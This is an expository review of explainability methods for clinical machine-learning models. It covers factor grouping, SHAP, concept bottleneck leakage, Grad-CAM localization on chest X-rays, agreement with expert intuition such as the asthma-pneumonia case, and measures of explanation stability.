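In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) tested grouping on a model that was supposed to be readable already. It predicts arm lymphedema, a lasting swelling of the arm, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. They trained neural networks on data from 4,177 patients, 259 of whom developed the swelling, and extracted 207 if-then rules averaging 3.5 conditions each. One patient can trigger several rules at once, and the rules use 79 attributes with names such as "NODES_REMOVED".

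AI researchers and clinicians sorted the 79 attributes into 29 clinical factors, such as BMI, smoking and tumour size. To rank the factors for a patient, the software looks only at the rules that the patient triggers:

$$s_i=\max_j\left(\frac{c_j}{c_{\text{all}}}\cdot\frac{n_{ij}}{d_j}\cdot 100\,\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

Here $c_j$ is the coverage of rule $j$ (how many past patients it fits) and $c_{\text{all}}$ is the total coverage of the triggered rules. The rule has $d_j$ attributes, of which $n_{ij}$ belong to factor $i$. The last fraction is the share of triggered rules that mention the factor. Suppose a patient triggers four rules with equal coverage and three attributes each. If BMI supplies one attribute in three of the rules, it scores ¼ × ⅓ × 75, or 6.25. If smoking supplies two attributes in a single rule, it scores ¼ × ⅔ × 25, or about 4.2. The method therefore favours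 factors that appear in many of the triggered rules. A final step converts the scores to a scale that ends at 1. These two become 0.998 and 0.985, which would look the same on a chart unless the software rescaled them.

The user study had 30 participants, some of whom were AI experts. One gave incomplete answers, leaving 29. Participants saw four patient profiles in three formats (the raw rules, a radar chart of the factors and a ranked list of the factors with percentages) and rated each format from 1 to 5.

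| Format | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| Ranked list | 3.85 | 3.82 |

Participants rated both factor displays as far more interpretable than the raw rules (p < 0.001). Ratings for the radar chart and the list did not differ significantly, and AI experts gave much the same ratings as other participants.

The ratings make a good case against showing raw rules. It is harder to say what made the other formats better, because grouping, weighting and layout all changed together. Participants also rated how well they understood the formats, and nobody tested whether they did. The study doesn't report how many of the 29 were clinicians. (Experiments that compare charts with text more directly belong to the question of format.)

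Umbrico and colleagues also checked fidelity. They replaced each patient's top-ranked attributes, up to ten, with values from other patients and measured the average drop in the model's support for its prediction. The drop was 0.378 for SHAP's ranking, 0.299 for a plain count of how often each attribute appeared in the triggered rules, 0.259 for the new score, 0.225 for LIME and 0.039 for a random order. So the new score finds attributes that matter, but less well than the plain count does. This test used the 79 attributes, while participants saw the 29 factors, so the effect of grouping on fidelity remains unknown.

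Grouping could mislead clinicians here for two reasons. First, the score has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a factor that raises the risk from one that lowers it. Second, some attributes record only that information is missing. One of these, for unknown diabetes status, was in LIME's top five for more than 99% of patients. The published list of factors has none for missing data, so this attribute presumably counts towards "Diabetes". A clinician who reads that diabetes contributed to the risk would not guess that the patient's diabetes status was unknown.

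### Percentages, reference ranges and trends

The scoping review of hospital systems covers health professionals' views on such displays from 16 studies. They preferred risk as a percentage, which makes patients easier to compare. One objection to decimals was that a figure like 58.6% implies precision that the evidence may not support. The professionals also wanted to see the direction of a trend, reference information about the patient, and critical data in tables or graphs rather than paragraphs.

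Several of these recommendations have little supporting evidence. The preference for whole numbers comes from two studies, and the request for trend directions comes only from Barda and colleagues. Three studies support grouping, but two of them examined the same system.

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed the clinicians three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure, which a model had calculated from seven blood measurements. Twelve of the 15 ranked a SHAP bar chart first, and its average rank was 1.26. A table of hypothetical changes that would alter the prediction averaged 2.20, and a short rule with two thresholds averaged 2.53.

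This seems to conflict with the review, in which four of the five studies that used SHAP reported that clinicians had trouble reading its plots or values. The German chart may have been easier to read because it had only seven bars, each for a blood measurement that cardiologists know, whereas a participant in one of the earlier studies complained of "too many dots in the plot". Haas and colleagues also introduced each format briefly before asking about it, which may have helped. Even so, seven of the 15 participants were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant.

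Participants still found things missing from the chart. A nurse wanted normal ranges on it, and a cardiologist said that for several measurements the trend matters more than a single value. Another said he learned little from a risk of 83%, but would call the patient at once if the risk had risen tenfold. Barda and colleagues heard similar requests. A predicted risk of 40% is more alarming if the usual risk is 2%, and a patient whose risk has just risen may need attention sooner than one whose risk has been high for days.

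A normal range shows whether a potassium result is unusual among healthy people, while a SHAP bar shows how far that result moved the model's output from its average. A normal result can therefore have a long bar, so a chart that shows both should clearly distinguish them.

Familiar formats can mislead in other ways. Six of the 15 participants read the table's three hypothetical patients as one patient at three times, presumably because rows of blood results on a hospital screen usually show one patient over time. The table also included a sodium level that one cardiologist called "incompatible with life". In the COVID-19 study from the review, physicians wrongly assumed that the severity score used the vital signs displayed beside the X-ray. Clinicians want context such as vital signs, but the display has to separate it from the explanation.

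### Models that predict clinical concepts first

Grouping translates a model's inputs after the fact. A concept bottleneck model works in clinical terms from the start. It has two stages:

$$\hat c=f(x),\qquad \hat y=g(\hat c)$$

The first stage, $f$, turns the patient's data $x$ into scores $\hat c$ for concepts that experts have named, such as kidney failure. The second stage, $g$, predicts the outcome $\hat y$ from those scores alone. A clinician can check the concept scores against the patient and correct a wrong one to see how the prediction changes.

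Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, built a model along these lines from 22,944 intensive care admissions. It first predicts six organ scores from SOFA, a standard scale that grades the failure of the lungs, heart and circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system. It then combines them into a risk of death within 24 hours:

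$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{6}\alpha_j(x)\,\hat c_j\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. As printed, the formula can't give a risk below 50%, because nothing in the sum is negative, so the working model presumably includes a constant. Kumar and colleagues found that the model predicted deaths about as well as a similar network without the concepts.

The explanation is in excellent clinical terms, since intensive care doctors already use SOFA. But the weights $\alpha_j$ come from the whole record $x$, not from the six scores. Two patients with identical organ scores can therefore get different risks, and the display would show only that the kidneys were weighted more heavily for one of them. The cause could be anything in the record. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats routes like this, which let other information reach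 the prediction, as one source of concept leakage.

Leakage means that a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. It can happen even when the scores are $g$'s only input. Suppose that 100 patients all have kidney failure and half of them die. The label "kidney failure" is the same for everyone, so it can't be used to predict which of them will die. But the model's scores are decimals, and training may set them to 0.68 for 40 of the patients who die and 10 who survive, and to 0.62 for the rest. A clinician would read both scores as "yes, kidney failure", but $g$ can use the difference to predict an 80% chance of death for the first group and a 20% chance for the second.

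*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

where $c$ is the true concept label and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. In the example, the uncertainty is 1 bit given the label alone and 0.72 bits given the score as well, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

Some of this leakage may be harmless. If patients with a score of 0.68 have worse kidney failure, the extra information is about the kidneys, and clinicians would want the model to use it. The formula still counts it as leakage because the label records only yes or no. Leakage is damaging when the score contains unrelated information, such as the patient's age.

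*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that checking concept accuracy won't reveal leakage. It proposes training one simple classifier to predict the outcome from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the model's concept scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information that the labels don't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separately measures what a score leaks about the outcome and what it leaks about other concepts.

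*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied these two measures to four designs. For leakage about the outcome, a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and the worst design scored 0.108. The best score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing because the prediction doesn't use them, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is good.

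The direct fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage. This stops the leakage in the kidney example, but it also discards the model's uncertainty, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) aims to preserve while reducing leakage.

### Testing heat maps against expert-marked regions

For images, the most common remedy is still the heat map. Class activation mapping is one of the simplest ways to make one. The last layers of many image networks divide the picture into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and record how strongly each of many learned patterns appears in each cell. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in a cell and $w_k$ is that pattern's weight for a finding such as pneumonia, the map is

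$$M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k\,A_k(u,v)$$

In these networks, the average of $M$ over the grid equals the model's score for pneumonia, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image and is not independent evidence that the score is right. Grad-CAM, the most popular method, extends the idea to other networks by calculating the weights from the model's gradients.

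A common test is whether the hottest point of the map falls inside the region that experts marked. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes a Stanford collection of chest X-rays that supports this test. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others marked the same images to show how well humans agree. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that in an earlier comparison of seven methods on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM did best and all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

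Saliency maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the Stanford images. The hottest point fell inside the expert outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results also varied widely by finding. With the convolutional network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital where the model was trained and 5% for pleural thickening at two hospitals in Hanoi.

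The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a heat map gains from position alone by drawing a box around its hot area and moving the box elsewhere, for instance to the centre of the image, without changing its size. By a lenient measure of overlap, a fixed box found every enlarged heart. On the Stanford images, the boxes from the heat maps beat the repositioned ones for only two of eight findings, while three radiologists who took the same test beat the repositioned boxes for four to seven.

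The maps are also blurry. Boxes from class activation mapping typically covered about six times the area the expert had marked, and those from Grad-CAM nearly three times.

Other kinds of image give mixed results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, reports a rate of 41% for Grad-CAM in a dedicated benchmark. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 91% on 912 CT images. The model's developers ran that test themselves, but tumours on CT may also be easier to locate than hazy changes on an X-ray.

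A heat map that misses the exact spot could still warn a clinician that the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues also tested this, by measuring how strongly the heat for each prediction concentrated on the chest rather than on the rest of the image, then checking whether this separated correct findings from false alarms. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, this measure did no better than chance. The model's own confidence did better, though not very well.

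In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heat map slightly raised the false-alarm rate. Adding the heat-map measure to a confidence-based warning system did not noticeably help at any hospital.

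The measure is crude because it counts heat on the wrong lung as being on the chest. A radiologist who compares the map with the particular finding has more information for judging the map.

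## Match to expert intuition: when agreement is evidence and when it misleads

Clinicians can rarely check an explanation against the model, so they are reassured when it matches what they already know. How much it should reassure them depends on what matched and on how often explanations for wrong predictions would also match.

### Why clinicians want a match

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, researchers interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Twelve said agreement with their own thinking affects how much they trust a system. One practical reason is that a busy nurse can use an explanation that fits to decide which vital sign to look into. One senior doctor also wondered whether information out of context would only make them less certain.

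However, six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. When two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, participants were mostly unconcerned, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. But every alert in these interviews was correct, so no participant had to judge a plausible explanation for a false alarm.

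### Features, direction and reasoning

An explanation can match expert intuition by including the features an expert would name, by giving their effects the direction an expert expects, or by following the steps of clinical reasoning. It can easily do one of these without the others.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a 14-item checklist that includes clinicians' ratings of an explanation's relevance to the task, coherence with clinical knowledge and usefulness for action, each on a four-point scale. They advise against adding the ratings up, because a relevant feature may still be useless. A long hospital stay, for example, signals a higher risk of deterioration, but clinicians cannot undo it.

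Features are the easiest to compare, since researchers can count how many of an explanation's top features are on an expert's list. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did this for models that predict whether a child will return to hospital within 30 days. Senior administrators had suggested five predictors: earlier inpatient visits, earlier emergency visits, age, a socioeconomic index, and whether the stay lasted more than a day. The top five features of a logistic regression included one of these predictors. According to the paper, SHAP's top five included at least three.

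The published SHAP list doesn't clearly support that claim. It contains earlier inpatient stays, length of stay, and three features about laboratory tests and the type of admission. Only one of these matches, or two if length of stay counts as "more than a day". *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with retrained models, reports two matches. The number of matches therefore depends on what counts as the same feature, which researchers should decide before making the comparison.

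The follow-up also compared the explanations with a standard that doesn't depend on opinion, the hospital's records of which vital sign had triggered the alarm. Among patients whose deterioration the models had predicted correctly, SHAP's top feature matched that sign for 48% with a boosted-tree model and 69% with a neural network. Another method, which traces the network's output back through its layers, reached 73%. After the researchers excluded patients whose top feature was administrative, such as length of stay, all three figures rose to between 75% and 80%.

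This rise is less encouraging than it looks. Administrative features ranked highest for 37% of the boosted-tree predictions, and an administrative feature cannot match a vital sign. Excluding those predictions raises the match rate from 48 out of 100 to 48 out of 63, or 76%, without improving any explanation. The excluded explanations were not necessarily wrong, because the model may have relied on length of stay.

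Researchers measure agreement on direction with sign agreement, the share of common top features to which two explanations give the same sign. For the deterioration models, SHAP's signs for the boosted trees and the neural network agreed on 99% of leading features, 86% of the top five and 58% of all features. This compares two models, but the same calculation works with an expert's expected directions in place of one model's signs.

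Reasoning is much harder to compare, because a feature attribution contains no steps. Under CLIX-M, raters judge whether an explanation is consistent with clinical reasoning, and developers report how explanations relate to the course of a patient's illness. But a rater who sees only features and their signs (positive or negative) has to supply the reasoning, which may not be what the model used.

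*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in intensive care data where agreement with clinicians was misleading. The ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes was the most important feature both for a model that predicted deaths and for clinicians' judgments of risk. Clinicians used it as a sign of how well the lungs were working. But 54% of patients had no recorded ratio, and the software had filled in the average, 332.6. Nearly all of these patients were breathing without a tube, while 60% of those with a real measurement were intubated. The model could therefore use the ratio to identify intubated patients. A chart with this feature at the top would look right to any intensive care doctor, even though the model's use of the ratio was unrelated to theirs.

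### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known mismatch comes from a project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The aim was to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

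The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in the talk *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

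The rule was accurate about past patients but dangerous for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that followed it might send people with asthma home without the care that had made their risk low. Testing the model on more patients from the same records wouldn't reveal the danger. Those patients had received the same care, so the asthma rule would improve the model's test score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't see what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so looked low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a protective effect, but a person could correct this by changing one coefficient.

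Caruana and colleagues went back to the problem with a more accurate model that people can still read. It is a generalized additive model with some pairs of features added:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the risk of death, and each $f_j$ is a curve that people can plot and edit. Caruana and colleagues trained and tested the model on 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again showed asthma as protective. It also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which they suspect has a similar cause.

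Counting the features that experts also use would have missed the fault, because asthma is a sensible thing to consider in pneumonia and only the direction of its effect was wrong. Deciding what to do about the mismatch also required knowing how the hospitals treated asthma.

The repair also takes judgment. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But if people with asthma also arrive earlier in their illness, some of their lower risk is already present when the hospital decides whether to admit them, and a large positive value could overcorrect. Deleting the term may not remove the whole pattern, because wheezing, another of the model's 46 features, could capture part of it.

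### When experts and data disagree

Experts are not always right. Gennatas and colleagues tested expert knowledge more systematically, with 126 rules that predict death in intensive care. Each rule defines a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness. Fifteen clinicians estimated whether each group's risk was higher or lower than average. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' estimates and by actual deaths, and examined the rules on which the two rankings differed most.

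Some of these were faults in the data. The database had given intubated patients the lowest possible consciousness score because staff couldn't test their responses. About 19% of intubated patients died, compared with 28% of non-intubated patients whose scores really were very low. In other cases, the clinicians seemed to be mistaken. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other readings were fairly good, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood.

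A strange pattern can also be true and harmless. In a separate model for hospital readmission, Caruana and colleagues found that patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk. Many were dialysis patients, who came in once or twice a week and received regular care.

| Surprising pattern | Probable reason | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia | Faster, more intensive treatment | Remove or reverse the effect |
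| Very low consciousness scores are less deadly than expected | Intubated patients got the lowest score by default | Correct the data |
| Patients over 80 with fairly good readings die less often than expected | Clinicians overestimate the effect of age | Keep the pattern |
| Very frequent outpatient visits lower the risk of readmission | Dialysis patients get regular care | Keep the pattern |

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether expert agreement helps to pick out the patterns worth keeping by removing the rules that clinicians disagreed with most. Performance fell on patients from the original database, but improved on a recoded version of the same records and on new patients from later years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made performance worse. These results are good evidence for the requirement, because patterns that made sense to clinicians were more likely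 to survive a change in the data. However, all the patients came from one hospital.

Experts also disagree with each other, so "matches expert intuition" may only mean "matches this expert". CLIX-M recommends asking several. Gennatas and colleagues propose penalising each rule by

$$\frac{|\Delta R_k|}{s_k}$$

where $\Delta R_k$ is the difference between the clinicians' ranking of rule $k$ and the data's, and $s_k$ is the spread of the clinicians' answers. If a rule is 40 places out and the spread is 0.5, the penalty is 80. If the spread is 1, it falls to 40, because a divided panel is a weaker reason to overrule the data.

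### Building agreement into a model

Developers can also require a model to match expert intuition from the start. A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect, for instance by requiring that predicted risk never falls as a fever rises, so that $f(a)\le f(b)$ for any temperatures $a<b$.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets physicians impose monotonicity on an additive model after training. Suppose risk should never fall as temperature rises, but three neighbouring temperature ranges, from lowest to highest, have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0 and contain 30, 10 and 20 patients. The tool replaces the first two scores with their weighted average, (30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6)/40 = 0.825, and leaves the third at 1.0. This is the smallest change, weighted by patients, that removes the dip.

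A physician used the tool on a sepsis model trained on 26,564 children and smoothed out several dips in predicted risk between 104 and 105.5°F. The worry was that a very ill child whose temperature fell in one of these dips might not trigger the model. The constraint covered only high temperatures, since an abnormally low temperature is also a sign of sepsis.

The researchers did not treat every odd shape the same way. Predicted risk was lowest when children took about five fewer breaths a minute than normal for their age. The researchers accepted this because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the textbook range suggests. Their explanation may be right, but the patients were children, and it is easy to think of a reason for a pattern after seeing it.

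The tool recalculates accuracy after every edit, for all patients or a chosen subgroup. This guards against careless changes, but it doesn't show whether a repair like the asthma one is correct. If the test patients received the same special care as the training patients, the correct edit will lower the measured accuracy.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, deal with the choice of features instead. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either, and ordinary training may pick the one that no clinician would recognise. Their method adds a penalty that makes known risk factors cheaper:

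$$\text{EYE}=U+\sqrt{U^2+K}$$

$U$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on unfamiliar features, and $K$ is the sum of the squared weights on known risk factors.

Suppose two features are perfectly correlated and need a combined weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the known risk factor, 2 if it is all on the unfamiliar feature, and about 1.21 if it is split evenly, so the model uses the known factor. If both features are known risk factors, the penalty for an even split is 0.71, so the model keeps both. A standard lasso penalty would be 1 in all of these cases.

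The researchers tested the method on predicting *Clostridium difficile* infection, with 4,739 features including 264 known risk factors, and on predicting deaths in intensive care, with 130 features including 16 known risk factors. In the table, "match" is average precision, which is 1 if every known risk factor ranks above every other feature.

| Model | Infection: match | Infection: AUC | Intensive care: match | Intensive care: AUC |
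|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE penalty | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Known risk factors only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE with a shuffled expert list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

The penalty greatly improved the match with little loss of accuracy, whereas using only known risk factors reduced accuracy a lot. For the last row, the researchers labelled random features as "known". The labels had little effect on the infection model, as they should, but the intensive care model scored 0.589, apparently measured against the shuffled list. Wang, Oh and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlations between its features. If so, the model could have been made to match almost any list, and its match with the real list is weak evidence that the list is right.

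### What a plausible explanation is worth

Suppose a system's advice is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. Clinicians find the explanation plausible for 90% of the right answers (720 patients) and 80% of the wrong ones (160). When the explanation is plausible, the chance that the advice is right is 720 out of 880, or about 82%, compared with 80% before seeing the explanation. If clinicians found the explanation plausible for only 30% of the wrong answers (60 patients), the chance would be 720 out of 780, or about 92%.

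Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{plausible})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The odds start at 4 to 1. They rise to 4.5 to 1 in the first case and to 12 to 1 in the second.

| Plausible when right | Plausible when wrong | Chance advice is right if plausible | Chance advice is right if implausible |
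|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | Never happens |

In all these examples, an implausible explanation would change the clinician's mind more than a plausible one. This fits the argument in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) that implausible explanations are the really useful ones.

Developers who improve explanations only by making them look better get the result in the bottom row. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Its output will sound convincing, but nothing ties it to what the model computed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility as one goal for explanations, partly because it improves acceptance. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their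 Social Attribution* (2020) objects that readers want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded of it, and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. The objection seems right for clinical advice, where acceptance helps only if the advice is good.

The same criticism doesn't quite apply to a credible model, as Wang, Oh and colleagues define it, because the model does use the risk factors it displays. But it displays them whether its prediction for a particular patient is right or wrong, so their match to expert intuition won't help a clinician spot the wrong predictions. Any benefit has to come from better predictions.

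To find out which row a real system is in, researchers need plausibility ratings for both right and wrong predictions, from clinicians who don't know which predictions are right. The comparison with recorded alarms used only correct predictions, so it gives no figure for the second column. CLIX-M makes a good start by asking developers to compare the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions.

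### Confirmation bias

The calculation assumes that clinicians judge the explanation fairly, but they may notice only the features that support what they already think. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in 23 health professionals, who decided whether to admit ten imaginary cancer patients with COVID-19. A tool recommended admission or discharge. For the first five patients it showed only a score, and for the last five it added a SHAP chart and a plot of past patients.

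| Final decision | Median time, score only | Median time, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues interpret the faster agreement (p = 0.04) as a sign of confirmation bias. The slower disagreement could mean that explanations made people think harder when they disagreed, but the slowdown was not significant (p = 0.17).

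Practice could also account for the faster agreement, because everyone saw the patients in the same order and the explanations always came last. A quick decision also isn't necessarily careless. The bigger problem is that the study recorded only final decisions. Someone who agreed with the tool may already have held that view, which would fit confirmation bias, or may have just followed the recommendation. Many did follow it in the two cases where the researchers had deliberately made the advice wrong. Asking participants for a decision before showing them the advice would show which had happened.

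Even a fair-minded clinician can count the same evidence twice. If a doctor suspects sepsis because of a fever, and the explanation lists the fever, the match feels like a second opinion even though both judgments rely on the same thermometer reading. An error in that reading would affect both.

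## Stability when patient measurements deviate

A slightly wrong thermometer reading can change an explanation while the prediction stays almost the same. An explanation can also change when the patient's data are identical, because the software drew different random samples or compared the patient with different past patients. A clinician who sees two different explanations for one patient can't tell which of these caused the difference.

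### Where the changes come from

Measurement errors, repeated tests and filled-in missing values are all feature deviations, small changes in the data a model receives about a patient. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) found that the choice of method for filling in missing values affects SHAP values more as the share of missing data grows. In one of its comparisons, the mean squared error of the SHAP values was 0.005 with 20% of the data missing and 0.041 with 80% missing.

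Random sampling inside the explanation method is a separate problem. LIME creates its altered copies of the patient at random, so a second run fits the linear model to different copies. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this causes most trouble for patients who are near a decision boundary or unlike most others in the data. SHAP has to consider every subset of the features, and a model with 79 features has about 6 × 10²³ subsets. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, therefore tries only a random selection. (TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, calculates the values exactly.)

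SHAP also needs baseline data from past patients, whose values stand in for the features it treats as absent. A SHAP chart explains why this patient's risk differs from the average risk of those patients, so a new baseline slightly changes the comparison. Retraining changes the model itself, so the new explanation may accurately describe a new calculation.

| Source | What changes | Feature deviation? |
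|---|---|---|
| Measurement error or repeated test | The patient's data | Yes |
| Filled-in missing value | The patient's data | Yes |
| Random sampling | The copies or subsets that the method tries | No |
| Baseline data | The patients used for comparison | No |
| Retraining | The model | No |

### Three ways to measure stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, showed how large the problem can be. They altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see it. The classifier's probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heat map looked completely different. To put a number on this, they proposed the local Lipschitz estimate:

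$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for patient $x$, and $x'$ is a version of the patient's data within $\epsilon$ of the original. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the data. Software can't try every $x'$, so it searches for one that makes this ratio large within a limited number of attempts. For data such as yes-or-no answers, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead compare real cases that lie close together. They say that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods.

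Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

It gives the largest change in the explanation anywhere within distance $r$.

The third measure ignores the size of the attributions and compares only the features at the top of the list. If $T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the top $k$ features before and after, their overlap is

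$$J_k=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}$$

Two top-three lists that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5. This measure is closest to what a clinician notices, because many displays show only a few features.

### A model that takes the larger of two lab scores

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two lab scores, A and B, and the baseline for both is zero. A patient scores 5.1 on A and 5.0 on B. The laboratory repeats the tests and gets 5.0 on A and 5.1 on B. The model outputs 5.1 both times.

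A gradient attribution scores each feature by the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly. The attribution is (1, 0) at first, when only A affects the output, and (0, 1) after the repeat measurement, when only B does.

Revealing A first adds 5.1 and revealing it after B adds 0.1, so A's Shapley value is the average, 2.6. B adds 5.0 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. After the repeat, the two Shapley values swap.

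| | First test | Repeat | Size of change | Change per unit of input | Same top feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab scores | (5.1, 5.0) | (5.0, 5.1) | 0.14 | | |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 10 | No |
| Shapley values | (2.6, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.6) | 0.14 | 1 | No |

Shapley values are ten times as stable as the gradient here by the first two measures, but the two methods are equally bad by the third. With either method, a screen that shows only the top feature would show "A" in the morning and "B" in the afternoon.

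If the scores had swapped between 5.01 and 5.00 instead, the gradient would still have jumped by 1.41, and its change per unit would have been 100. This ratio grows without limit as the scores get closer. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do.

The gradient is still correct, because it describes the effect of a small rise in each score, and that effect changed between the two tests.

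### Realistic deviations and comparable units

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their estimate unitless, but this is true only if the features and attributions are first put on a common scale. Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 1.0 to 1.1 mg/dL and the explanation changes by 0.02, a ratio of 0.2. In µmol/L, the unit many hospitals use, the same rise is 8.8 and the ratio is about 0.002. Maximum sensitivity has a similar problem, because the units determine which changes fall within distance $r$. The attributions need a common scale too, since one method may report percentage points of risk and another log-odds.

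Overlap avoids the problem of attribution units, but all three measures depend on which deviations the researcher tests. A simple distance limit lets a patient's age vary as freely as their blood pressure. It also allows the latest creatinine result to rise without the "change from minimum" feature calculated from it, a combination that can't occur in a real patient. A better test would simulate repeat readings using the laboratory's known error for each measurement, then recalculate every feature that depends on them.

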